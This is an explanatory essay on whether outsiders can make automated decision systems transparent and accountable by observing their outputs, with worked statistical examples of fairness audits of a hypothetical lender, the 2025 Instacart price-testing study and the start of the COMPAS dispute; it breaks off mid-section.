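# Observing a system's outputs as a basis for transparency and accountability in automated decisions

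## The question and the argument behind it

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a case that a computer system makes or largely determines. Computers routinely approve loan and credit card applications, choose taxpayers for audit, select air travellers for a search and grant or refuse visas, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues noted in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). A human official may still sign the decision letter. The term also covers software that only makes recommendations, according to the glossary of the primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021).

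A person subject to an automated decision usually learns the result and little else. Researchers, journalists and regulators have therefore tried to study automated systems from the outside, by collecting their decisions or feeding them test cases. People often fail to separate the question of whether this can make a system transparent from the question of whether transparency is enough to hold anyone accountable.

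### A lender and its applicants

In a hypothetical example, a loan applicant fills in a form with her income, debts, years in her current job and postcode, and the lender's software answers "approved" or "refused". She sees that answer, but not the score behind it, the rule that turned her form into a score, or anybody else's answer. The software uses machine learning, so its decision rule came from patterns in the lender's records of past loans and was not written by a programmer. The lender is the provider, the organisation that builds or runs the system.

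Each answer is an output, which is what a system returns for a case. Other systems may output a score, a ranking or a price. Suppose a consumer group suspects that the software favours men. The group asks past applicants to send in the answers they received, and 500 women and 500 men reply. The software approved 240 of the women (48%) and 310 of the men (62%). The difference of 14 percentage points is the approval gap, which researchers call the demographic parity gap.

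The group used passive observation, collecting the system's outputs for ordinary cases without choosing any of the inputs. How much it can learn this way depends on whether it also sees the inputs. Diakopoulos (2013), in *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, distinguishes cases where an outsider sees both inputs and outputs from those where only the outputs are visible, and found that data journalists usually see only the outputs. For example, news organisations obtained New York City's computed rankings of its teachers through a freedom of information request, but the inputs to the ranking stayed hidden. The consumer group is in the same position if applicants send only their decision letters, but it can learn more if they also send copies of their forms.

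Querying is more active. The group submits applications of its own design and records the answers, perhaps raising the income on an otherwise identical form until a refusal turns into an approval. An observer who can query the system but see nothing else about it has black-box access. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur define this formally by treating the software as a function f. The auditor picks inputs x₁, …, x_N and observes only f(x₁), …, f(x_N). White-box access also lets the observer inspect the model's internals, such as its weights, which are the numbers learned from the data.

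The phrase "black box" has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) applies it to systems whose learned logic resists meaningful inspection even by experts, and contrasts them with "glass-box" systems, whose coefficients an auditor can read. Black-box access depends on what the observer can see, whichever kind of system is used. If the lender used a one-page table of points but kept it secret, the consumer group would have black-box access to a glass-box system.

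Testing becomes an audit when someone entitled or able to test the system assesses it systematically against stated criteria. In a black-box audit, as *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes it, the auditor has no access to the model's architecture, weights or training data. The method is older than the software, and *Data Patching* (2026) traces it to civil-rights studies of discrimination in housing and employment. Suppose the criterion for the lender is that approval rates for women and men may differ by at most five points. In Cen and Alur's notation the auditor computes

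g(f) = |approval rate for women − approval rate for men| − η,

where η is the tolerance, here 0.05, and the system complies if g(f) is zero or less. The consumer group's figures give 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09, so the lender fails. Strictly, the criterion concerns the software's approval rates across all applicants, and a thousand volunteers supply only an estimate of those. Still, nobody had to look inside the model to get the estimate. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* concentrates on the approval gap for this reason: it depends only on the system's outputs.

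### Three premises and a conclusion

Transparency here means that outsiders can know what they need to know about a system, though scholars disagree about what exactly that requires. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, who can judge it and impose consequences. This definition comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government, and most work on algorithms has adopted it, according to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021). In the example, the lender would have to explain itself, perhaps to a regulator, a court or, on Bovens's broad reading, a journalist.

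With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. From enough outputs, an outsider can work out how the system behaves.
2. Knowing its behaviour in this way makes the system transparent.
3. If a system is transparent, others can hold someone accountable for its decisions.

Conclusion: by observing enough outputs, outsiders can put themselves in a position to hold someone accountable for the system's decisions.

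The parts of the argument come from different sources. The classic form of premise 1 comes from Diakopoulos, who argued that even an opaque algorithm has an input and an output, so an investigator can vary the inputs, watch the outputs and piece together "a theory, or at least a story, of how the algorithm works". The qualification "or at least a story" matters because a story can fit the evidence and still be wrong.

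Rahwan (2017) states premise 2 most plainly in *Society-in-the-Loop*, which proposes governing algorithms through a kind of social contract. Rahwan holds that transparency must concern an algorithm's external behaviour and that access to its source code is irrelevant.

The thought behind premise 3 appears in *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability* (2018), which values transparency merely as a means towards accountability. Premise 3 makes the stronger claim that transparency is enough for accountability. That claim has had support. Kroll and colleagues call the belief that transparency will solve the problems of automated decisions the dominant position in the legal literature, though they wrote their article to argue against it. Ananny and Crawford, also critics, observe in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works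 and being able to govern it, which combines all the steps of the argument into one.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows, provided that "transparent" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Much of the argument's difficulty comes from this condition. If a lender counts as transparent once outsiders know its approval rates, premise 2 is safe, but premise 3 is harder to defend, because outsiders can know those rates without the lender having to explain itself. If transparency requires more, such as outsiders knowing the grounds for each refusal, premise 3 becomes more plausible but premise 2 becomes doubtful.

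### Why the argument attracts people

Observing outputs appeals to outsiders partly because they do not need the provider to disclose how its system works. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) describe the reasons decision-makers give for secrecy: disclosure would let people game the system, it would reveal trade secrets, and some models are inscrutable anyway. New York City's school officials, for instance, cite both gaming and trade secrecy for not telling parents how the admissions lottery combines priority rules with random numbers. Cofone and Strandburg distrust such claims because secrecy can just as easily hide a biased or careless design. An outsider who can learn enough from outputs does not have to win that dispute first. Diakopoulos recommends working from inputs and outputs as a more adversarial approach when neither law nor self-interest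 leads a company to disclose.

Cofone and Strandburg also give a reason for caution. They conclude that competitors will find a lender's software extremely difficult, if not impossible, to reverse engineer. A competitor can buy an ordinary industrial product and take it apart, but the lender keeps its software and releases only individual decisions, scattered across many applicants. Often only the lender can evaluate these decisions, because only it learns which borrowers repaid. A consumer group that wants only to measure an approval gap has a much easier job than a competitor trying to copy the model. But someone still has to gather the outputs, because one refused applicant with one letter knows almost nothing about how the system behaves.

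Machine-learned models are also hard to understand, even for people who have permission to read them. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* describes three sources of opacity, which are deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy and machine learning itself. Its examples include loan qualification and credit scoring. Publishing the source code would remove only the secrecy. Kroll and colleagues explain that the code of a machine learning system contains the method of learning, while the rule that decides cases emerges from the data, sometimes in ways that no human can explain. A reviewer might therefore read every line of the lender's code and still not know whom the software refuses. Outputs look attractive by comparison because anyone can understand "approved" and "refused".

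Providers are partly responsible for this difficulty. Cofone and Strandburg point out that decision-makers choose their type of model, and that a more explainable one often performs nearly as well. They add that even when nobody can read the model, providers can disclose useful information, such as the system's objectives and training data. Illegible models are therefore a reason to examine outputs, but a weaker reason to examine only outputs.

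Rahwan argues that society regulates human conduct by observing what people do and judging it against standards, not by inspecting neural circuitry, which suggests that it need not ask more of software. This argument has force against the view that software can be judged only by inspecting its code. It gives less support to relying on outputs alone, because people who judge conduct also ask for reasons and often care about intent. Kroll and colleagues ask how one would judge the intent of a piece of software, and one cannot tell how from its approvals and refusals. Rahwan himself allows that observation benefits when an algorithm can give explanations that humans can interpret.

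Software is in one respect easier to audit than human decision-making. Cen and Alur note that a black-box audit of human hiring would require an auditor to assemble everyone involved, give them a stack of applications and watch them decide, and they might well behave better than usual while being watched. With software, an auditor can run the same test thousands of times with little effort. Cen and Alur add that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the auditor is querying the same system that real applicants face.

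### Four things an observer may want to know

Someone who asks how a lender's software works may want to know what it decided, what it would decide in other cases, why it decides as it does, or who is answerable for it. Good evidence for answering one of these questions can be useless for answering another.

The consumer group's thousand letters record what the system decided, and the approval gap among those thousand people can be found with simple arithmetic. Premise 1 is based on records like these but covers more than they do, because "how the system behaves" includes what it would do with applications it has never received.

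A refused applicant needs this knowledge to tell whether another 3,000 a year would have changed the answer, and a regulator needs it to tell how next year's applicants will be treated. Premise 1 therefore depends heavily on what counts as "enough". Cen and Alur observe that if a system always gives the same answer to the same input, an auditor who could submit every possible input would recover its behaviour exactly. An auditor could not do this with the lender's system. If the form allows 200 values each for income and debts, 40 for years in the job and 1,000 postcodes, these four fields alone allow 1.6 billion different applications. Any real observer sees a tiny fraction of these and infers the rest, so whether premise 1 holds depends on how good that inference is.

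"Why" can refer to how the software works, for example whether it refused an applicant because of her debts or her postcode. It can also refer to the lender's reasons, including why a postcode counts at all and who thought that acceptable. Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions, and that someone who contests a decision may want to trace the choices that led to it. After working through five journalistic investigations, Diakopoulos likewise held that the question of "why" still needed an answer, and advised reporters to interview designers and read documents as well. This matters mainly for premise 2, because a perfect forecast of every approval and refusal might be enough to make a system transparent, but not if outsiders also need to know why.

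Premise 3 depends on who is answerable, which is a question about people and organisations. If the lender in the example had bought its software from a specialist firm, which built it on data from a credit bureau, the consumer group would find the same 14-point gap, but the thousand letters would not show which of the three companies should explain it. *Data Patching* lists developers, vendors, organisations, regulators and public agencies among those who might have to respond to a problem, and treats the presence of such an actor as a separate requirement of accountability. Identifying the actor is not enough, because an applicant who writes to the lender named on the refusal letter to ask for an explanation may get no reply.

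## What outputs can show

The lender's form allows 1.6 billion different applications, so no auditor can try them all, but a sample can answer many questions. A poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate in a country of 300 million as in one of 3 million, because the accuracy of an estimated percentage depends on the size of the sample and how it is chosen, and hardly at all on the size of the population. An approval rate is also a percentage, so an auditor can estimate it in the same way. Premise 1, that an outsider can work out a system's behaviour from enough outputs, is therefore strongest for rates and averages over many cases. It also does well on the narrower question of whether one particular input changes the answer, as long as the outsider can choose the inputs.

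### Why querying beats watching

Suppose the lender approves fewer women than men, and the women who apply also have lower incomes. An observer who only collects decisions cannot tell whether the software responds to sex, to income or to both. If she also has the application forms, she can compare women and men with similar incomes, but they may still differ in their debts or the credit history that the lender buys. An auditor who can query the software avoids this problem by submitting the same form twice and changing only the applicant's sex.

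*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) formalizes this. It examines how to find out what websites do with information about their visitors when outsiders cannot read the websites' programs. It uses the concept of interference from computer security, in which a sensitive input interferes with an output if changing only that input can change the output. The paper proves that interference exists exactly when the input can have a causal effect on the output. Auditors can therefore use experiments to investigate whether software uses a person's sex, drawing on established scientific methods for using control groups and accounting for chance. The paper also proves that an analyst who cannot read the program cannot detect such use with certainty, so these methods have to be statistical.

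Querying also lets an auditor test cases that have not come up yet. If no self-employed person over 60 has applied to the lender, an auditor can write such an application, while a passive observer has no decision to examine. This is one reason why Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, conclude that auditors should get at least black-box access. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a yearly bias audit, has rules that require auditors to use records of past decisions and allow test data only where those records are insufficient.

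The city's preference has some merit, because an approval gap describes actual applicants, and invented applications may not resemble real ones.

### Sampling real decisions

Suppose a regulator obtains the lender's records, draws 500 men and 500 women at random from last year's applicants, and finds that the software approved 300 of the men (60%) and 260 of the women (52%). The gap is 8 points. A different draw would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much the figure typically varies from draw to draw. For an approval rate p among n people, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two independent samples add up, so the standard error of the gap is

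√(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.52 × 0.48/500) = √0.000979 ≈ 0.031,

or about 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives 8 ± 6.1, or roughly 2 to 14 points. If the regulator repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals she computed this way would contain the true gap.

The interval excludes zero. If the lender had approved men and women at equal rates, a gap this large in either direction would appear in about one sample in a hundred, so the regulator has good evidence that men were approved at a higher rate among last year's applicants as a whole. She knows much less about the size of the gap. It could be 2 points, which would satisfy the five-point limit from the earlier example, or 14, nearly three times the limit. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many applicants. With 2,000 men and 2,000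 women and the same approval rates, it would run from about 5 to 11 points.

This calculation does not explain why the gap exists, and the interval accounts only for random sampling error. A consumer group that relies on volunteers may also get biased results because of who chooses to reply. Suppose the lender approves 56% of both sexes, but approved men are 18% more likely to reply than refused men, while refused women are 17% more likely to reply than approved women. The replies will then show approval rates of about 60% for men and 52% for women, the same eight-point gap. More volunteers would make the wrong figure look more precise without correcting it.

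Random sampling depends on access to the records. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of how data access affects the reliability of audits, concludes that independent auditors still struggle to get the data needed for even basic comparisons between groups. Sometimes the provider cooperates. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, gave outside auditors data and documentation after people raised concerns about one of its algorithms. The audits then revealed the algorithm's discriminatory impact.

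### Changing one attribute

An auditor can run a paired test without any records by submitting two applications that are identical except for one attribute and comparing the decisions. If the lender's software always produces the same decision for the same application, a single pair with different decisions proves that the attribute mattered for that applicant.

Many systems produce less steady outputs. Online advertisements, for example, change from one visit to the next for reasons unrelated to the visitor. According to Tschantz and colleagues, Guha and co-workers handled this in a study of Google's advertising by posing as one invented user twice and as a slightly different user once. The difference between the two identical visits measured the noise, and they counted a difference in the third visit as an effect only if it was larger. They found that a profile of a gay man drew many more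 advertisements for nursing schools, a connection few people would have thought to look for. In another experiment, Sweeney searched for characteristically black and white names and found that the black names brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrested" from one company.

Suppose an auditor submits 200 pairs of forms to a noisy lender. In 170 pairs, both forms get the same answer. In 24, the lender approves only the man, and in 6, only the woman. If sex made no difference, each of these 30 split pairs would be as likely to favour the woman as the man, like a coin toss. Thirty tosses produce 24 or more heads about seven times in ten thousand, so chance is a poor explanation. This calculation is a simple permutation test, which measures how often randomly reshuffling the labels "man" and "woman" would give a result at least as lopsided as the real one. Tschantz and colleagues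 favour these tests for auditing because they require little knowledge of the system's inner workings.

A paired test can miss a gap in approval rates between men and women. If the lender's form does not ask for the applicant's sex, the two forms in each pair are identical and the test shows no difference. The lender may still approve 60% of men and 52% of women because it weighs something that differs between them, such as years in the current job. A paired test also covers only the kinds of application that the auditor thought to write, and it works only if the provider cannot recognise test applications and treat them differently.

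### Pooling the answers of many people

When no single observer has enough cases, several can combine theirs. The way they combine them matters a great deal. Suppose that volunteers in two districts collect decisions from the lender:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North district | 80 of 100 (80%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | Women ahead by 5 points |
| South district | 6 of 20 (30%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | Women ahead by 5 points |
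| Counts added together | 86 of 120 (72%) | 52 of 120 (43%) | Men ahead by 28 points |

The volunteers will report that women do slightly better if they average their two gaps, but that men do far better if they add up their counts first. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because most of the women applied in the district where the lender refuses most people. Finding the overall approval gap requires adding the counts, but the district figures are still useful because they suggest where the gap comes from.

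*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* reports that small collections of outputs can badly mislead auditors. In one experiment, 20 honest auditors queried a language model that classified online comments as toxic or acceptable, each using a private set of comments. They estimated the gap between two groups' rates of favourable answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the sets were similar, the middle 90% of the estimates spanned 0.14. When the sets differed sharply, the spread was 1.81, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. Auditors can instead pool their results by each sharing four numbers: how many cases they observed from each group, and how many of those got a favourable answer. Adding these counts gives exactly the gap that one auditor would find with all the sets, and the individual cases stay private.

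However, nobody can check those four numbers. In the same setting, with a true gap of 23 points, adding two dishonest participants who submitted invented counts to the 20 honest ones moved the estimate into the range that counted as fair. Under the proposed defence, everyone reports in rounds of fixed size, and participants whose reports do not fit their earlier ones are given less weight. With this defence, no badly or moderately unfair model passed as fair, even when 49% of the participants were dishonest, although models close to the limit remained hard to judge. The method assumes that someone has approved every participant in advance, so that one person cannot join under many names. An open online appeal for volunteers does not meet that condition.

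### An audit as a hypothesis test

A regulator eventually has to decide whether the lender complies, and an interval from 2 to 14 points does not decide it. Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor begins with a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. In their notation g(f) is the approval gap minus the tolerance, so if the auditor presumes that the lender complies, the two hypotheses are

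H₀: g(f) ≤ 0 (the lender complies) and H₁: g(f) > 0 (it does not).

The auditor can mistakenly find a compliant lender in violation, which is a false positive, or clear a lender that is in violation, which is a false negative. Auditors usually cap the rate of false positives, often at 5%, and then look for the decision rule that catches the most violations under that cap. The cap is called the significance level, and it is separate from the tolerance.

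In the example with 500 men and 500 women, a tolerance of five points and a significance level of 5%, the auditor may reject the presumption only if the observed gap exceeds 5 + 1.645 × 3.1, or about 10 points. The regulator observed a gap of 8 points, so the lender passes even though the best available estimate of its gap is above the limit. The test is also weak. If the true gap were 8 points, a test with samples of this size would detect the violation only about one time in four. With 2,000 of each sex, the chance would rise to about 60%.

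If the lender instead counts as non-compliant until the evidence shows otherwise, the same thousand records count against it. Even identical observed approval rates in samples of 500 would not quite rule out a true gap of five points, so the lender would have to hand over more records to clear itself.

Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, and the evidence needed to reject it to the burden of proof. If the law presumes compliance, the burden falls on the auditor, and a provider does best by releasing as little data as possible. If the law presumes non-compliance, the provider gains by releasing more. Cen and Alur point out that the rules for Local Law 144 call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but don't name the null hypothesis. A significant result can only reject a null hypothesis, not confirm it, so if the audit presumes compliance,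 an employer whose hiring tool complies could supply data for years without reaching significance.

The comparison with law has limits. A significance level of 5% means that the test would wrongly condemn at most 5% of compliant lenders. A court wants to know something closer to the chance that a condemned lender is guilty, which is not necessarily 95% because it also depends on how common violations are. Cen and Alur also warn about repeated testing. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level could have up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if every system complied.

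### Stopping early

Queries cost money, and providers may limit how many an outsider can make, so an auditor would like to stop as soon as the result is clear. Sequential tests make this possible because they account for repeated checks. Repeating an ordinary significance test after each response and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) gives such a procedure for an auditor who sends applications to a credit-approval system one at a time. After each answer, the auditor finds the pair of approval rates that best fits the results so far among pairs that break the limit, and the best-fitting pair among those that respect it. She declares a violation once the first pair makes the results at least 16 times as probable as the second does, and compliance once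 the second makes them nearly five times as probable as the first does. Otherwise she sends another query, up to 4,000 in total. The two thresholds come from a classical test with error rates of 5% and 20%, but Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat them as working settings and do not guarantee those rates.

They tried the procedure on neural networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with a tolerance of five points. The auditor needed 191 queries on average for a network with a gap of 17.2 points between men and women, and 2,349 for one with a gap of 9.2 points. Stopping early made the procedure less reliable in this harder case. Five of the 20 runs ended without a verdict, whereas a conventional test that used all 4,000 queries was right every time. None of the 20 runs wrongly cleared the network.

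More detailed outputs can reduce the number of queries an audit needs. A refusal looks the same whether the applicant missed the cut-off narrowly or by a wide margin, while a score shows the difference. When Pitsiorlas and colleagues let the auditor see logits, the raw numbers that a network produces before it converts them into probabilities, the average number of queries fell from 2,349 to 708 for the network with the smaller gap and from 191 to 77 for the other. However, these audits compare average logits, which are only a proxy for approval rates, and seeing logits did not always help. On another criterion, which compares only the people who merit a favourable decision, two compliant networks usually passed when the auditor saw only decisions, but the audits based on logits mostly ended without a verdict.

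An auditor who chooses queries well also needs fewer of them. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps two stand-in models, one as unfair and the other as fair as possible given the answers so far, and then queries the cases on which they disagree most. On a deliberately biased hate-speech detector, the method reached the required accuracy with 144 queries, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. The advantage was much smaller for a looser estimate (80 against 452). The study measured how well the detector ranked comments from different groups, which is harder to estimate than an approval gap. For an approval gap, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that extra queries help more than access to the model's internals, since the gap is only the difference between two averages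 of outputs.

### The same groceries at different prices

In September 2025 three American organisations tested whether Instacart, a large online grocery platform, showed different people different prices for the same goods. They were Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank; Consumer Reports, which tests products for its members; and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes the test, which they ran without Instacart's help.

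The researchers ran five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target store. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store on Instacart, and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time. They chose pickup so that delivery charges could not affect the prices, then sent in screenshots and answers about their age, race, sex and income. For the fifth test, the volunteers sat together in a conference room in Washington, D.C., which ruled out their location as a cause of any difference. In total, 437 people took part. The researchers discarded incomplete or incorrect submissions and analysed the remaining 193.

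About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23%. At one Washington Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average, and in Seattle the same basket cost some shoppers $114.34 and others $123.93. Shoppers also fell into groups whose members all saw the same set of prices. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly every shopper belonged to one of seven such groups.

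A paired test of the lender changes one thing about the applicant and keeps the rest of the form the same. Here the researchers did the reverse, keeping the request the same and varying the people. This suits their main question well, because two screenshots showing different prices for the same eggs at the same store and moment are enough to show that Instacart did not have a single price, even though the volunteers, as the researchers acknowledge, were unrepresentative of American shoppers. Representativeness matters more for the averages, which also depend on the items and stores that the researchers picked. Their estimate that the differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year needs even more caution. A family would lose that much only if it was repeatedly assigned to an expensive group. If Instacart reassigned families at random, savings on some trips would offset losses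 on others.

The researchers also checked whether some groups of shoppers paid more, by comparing average prices between groups and by using regression, which estimates the effect of several characteristics at once. Differences by age, race, sex, income and past use of Instacart were small and statistically insignificant. That fits Instacart's reply that it assigned customers to price groups at random. But 193 people across five stores are too few to rule out modest effects, and the researchers could not test for anything they had not asked about, such as what a shopper had recently browsed.

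The public learned some things from the companies' replies that no number of price screenshots could have revealed. Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's publicly displayed prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

The study came out on 9 December 2025, and the reaction was quick. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to the company or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, within two weeks. On 22 December Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests, while denying that they had ever drawn on personal data, demographics or individual shopping behaviour. It kept the right to offer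 different promotions and discounts. In January 2026 New York's attorney general demanded details of its pricing and of its agreements with 14 retailers and brands. (A $60 million settlement between Instacart and the FTC, also from December, concerned delivery fees and subscriptions and had nothing to do with the study.)

In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on personalised pricing. As the House Oversight Committee (2026) summarised it in a letter to the agency, a company may break the law if it uses personal data to set a price without clearly disclosing this, where consumers would not expect it. Whether such a policy would have covered Instacart's tests depends on whether personal data was used to set the prices. The study found price variation but did not establish that personal data caused it, as James (2026) notes in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*.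 James also reports that in October the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document the inputs, tools and procedures behind their prices. Each has 45 days from receiving its order to respond, and the FTC can ask a federal court to compel any that does not.

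## Why the same outputs fit different explanations

The screenshots of Instacart's prices were consistent with the company's claim that it assigned shoppers to price groups at random, but also with the use of some personal detail that the researchers never asked about. This is an example of underdetermination, where the evidence fits several incompatible accounts of how a system works. Even when the provider is honest, underdetermination casts doubt on premise 1, that enough outputs reveal how a system behaves. An observer may not know what the system would do in untested cases, which rule it follows, why results differ between groups, or how the people it turned away would have fared.

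### Cases nobody has tried

Kroll and colleagues argue that no amount of testing can make an observer certain what a program would do with an input she has not tried. Even an input that differs very slightly from a tested one may get a different answer. Suppose the lender's software has a bug. It reads "40" in the field for years in the current job as a missing entry, and refuses the application. If one applicant in 10,000 enters 40, the chance that 1,000 random applications include at least one such case is

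1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. The auditor would need about 30,000 random queries for a 95% chance of meeting the bug once. Even then she would see only a refusal, which looks like any other refusal.

This bug changes the overall approval rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so an auditor measuring an approval gap can ignore it, but the software refuses the applicant with 40 years in the same job every time. Sampling can show that a fault is rare. If the auditor could recognise the bug and found no instance in 1,000 random queries, she could conclude with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than about 3 applicants in 1,000. Even rare faults can do great harm, though. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation machine that went into use on the strength of its manufacturer's claims, with a subtle software bug that led to six accidents and three deaths.

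Choosing queries carefully helps only if the auditor already knows something about the software. The query-saving method of Hartmann and colleagues works best when its stand-in models resemble the audited system. *Fairness Auditing* (2026), which studies companies that manipulate their models, cites a proof that no black-box strategy beats uniform random sampling when the class of possible models is flexible enough.

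Kroll and colleagues also point to a more fundamental limit, noncomputability. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Any such checker would be wrong about a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. So no general procedure can determine, for every lending program, whether it ever refuses people because of their postcode.

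These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but an auditor needs only a method that works for the program she is auditing. They also apply to people who can read the code, so they give no special reason to distrust outputs. The lender's form allows a finite number of different applications, so the obstacle is the number of queries needed to test them. Kroll and colleagues accept that testing can establish particular properties of restricted kinds of program, especially those designed to be tested. For example, if the software treats all incomes between 30,000 and 35,000 alike, one test covers the whole range, but someone has to read the code to know that.

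### Two rules with the same record

One lender in a city might approve anyone who earns at least 30,000, while another approves anyone with a northern postcode. If everyone in the north earns at least 30,000 and everyone in the south earns less, the two lenders make identical decisions, and nobody can tell from those decisions alone which lender uses which rule, however many there are.

In a real city, income and postcode would match less closely. If they lead to the same decision for 98% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 people whom the two lenders would treat differently, and only those 20 help to tell the rules apart. With rules this simple, one of them would be enough. But real software weighs many factors at once, and the 20 may also have unusual debts or work histories, so a thousand records can provide very little evidence about the rule.

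An auditor with black-box access can submit an application for an invented, well-paid applicant from the south and see the decision. This resolves much of the ambiguity, but she can vary only the information she submits. If the lender buys each applicant's credit history from a bureau, she can't vary that history.

Two programs can also give the same answer to every possible input and still work differently. Suppose a lender refuses everybody from one postcode. An employee may have typed that postcode into a blocklist, or the software may have learned from past loans to count the area heavily against an applicant. Most people would judge the lender differently in the two cases, although the refusals are the same. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about audits that compare related inputs. When a program treats two related inputs very differently, the cause may be a special rule written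 for one of them, an ordinary boundary between categories, or a decision rule that is very sensitive to small changes. A black-box audit gives little evidence of which cause is responsible.

### Two situations with the same statistics

A lender can approve men and women at the same rate and still treat women badly. It might approve the men who are likely to repay but pick the women carelessly because it has little data about them. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) therefore proposed comparing people whose outcomes are the same. A lender satisfies their criterion, equalized odds, if men who would repay have the same chance of approval as women who would repay, and men who would default have the same chance as women who would default. Checking this requires only each person's decision or score, group and outcome. Hardt and colleagues call a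 test that uses nothing else "oblivious".

They then constructed two imaginary situations that no oblivious test can tell apart. In both, half the population belongs to group A and half to group B, and 88% of A but only 12% of B would repay. (The proportions are extreme because they make the mathematics neat.)

In the profiling situation, the lender can sum up each person's financial record as a number. The number is +1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would default, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The software then adds a point for members of A and subtracts one for members of B, perhaps using the language they speak at home to tell the groups apart. This improves its predictions, because A's members repay more often, but it gives people with the same record different scores if they belong to different groups.

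In the wealth situation, the score measures wealth, w, and a person repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2w)) regardless of group. Members of A get higher scores only because they are wealthier.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth so that scores, groups and outcomes occur in exactly the same combinations in both situations. If the lender approves everyone who scores above zero, these figures hold in both:

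| | Share of the group | Average score | Approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, would repay | 88% | 2 | 98% |
| A, would default | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| B, would repay | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| B, would default | 88% | −2 | 2% |

The lender fails equalized odds by the same margin in both situations. In the profiling situation, it could pass by ignoring group membership. In the wealth situation, it already ignores group membership and would have to subtract points from A and add them to B to pass, which Hardt and colleagues describe as a form of "corrective discrimination".

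More records would not show which causal explanation is right, because the two explanations produce identical statistics. Seeing the inputs does not help much either. Hardt and colleagues show that both explanations can fit a single data set containing home language, financial record and wealth, where wealth is the sum of the other two. To choose between them, an analyst has to know what the columns mean and make assumptions about what causes what.

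An auditor can query the system with different language on the form and see whether the score changes. But querying cannot show whether wealth makes people repay, because that is a fact about borrowers, which even the people who built the lender's software may not have known.

### Loans that nobody made

The construction assumes that the observer knows who would have repaid. A real lender learns this only about the people it approves. In the regulator's sample of 500 men and 500 women, the lender approved 300 men and 260 women. If 90% of the approved borrowers of each sex repaid, that would be 270 men and 234 women. Nobody knows how many of the 200 refused men and 240 refused women would have repaid.

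The share of creditworthy women the lender approved could be anywhere from 49% (234 of 474), if all the refused women would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. For men the range is 57% to 100%. The lender may therefore have favoured creditworthy men by as much as 51 percentage points or creditworthy women by as much as 43. Unlike a confidence interval, these ranges would not narrow with ten times as many records. Assuming that refused applicants are no better risks than approved ones helps little, since it raises the lower limit for women only from 49% to 52%.

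The lender could find out more by randomly approving a few applicants it would normally refuse, but that costs money and outsiders can't order it. Another option is to look for the missing outcomes in people's other accounts. Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, and counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Somebody whom one lender refused may still have accounts with others, so this method supplies some of the missing outcomes. However, default on any account is a different measure from default on a particular loan. At a common cut-off score, about 18% of people defaulted on some account, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%.

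### The dispute over COMPAS

All these difficulties came up in an argument about COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its questionnaire has 137 items, but most are not used in the risk score, according to the *Official Response to Science Advances* by its maker, equivant, formerly Northpointe. In 2016 Northpointe gave ProPublica, an American news organisation, the basics of its formula but kept the specific calculations secret.

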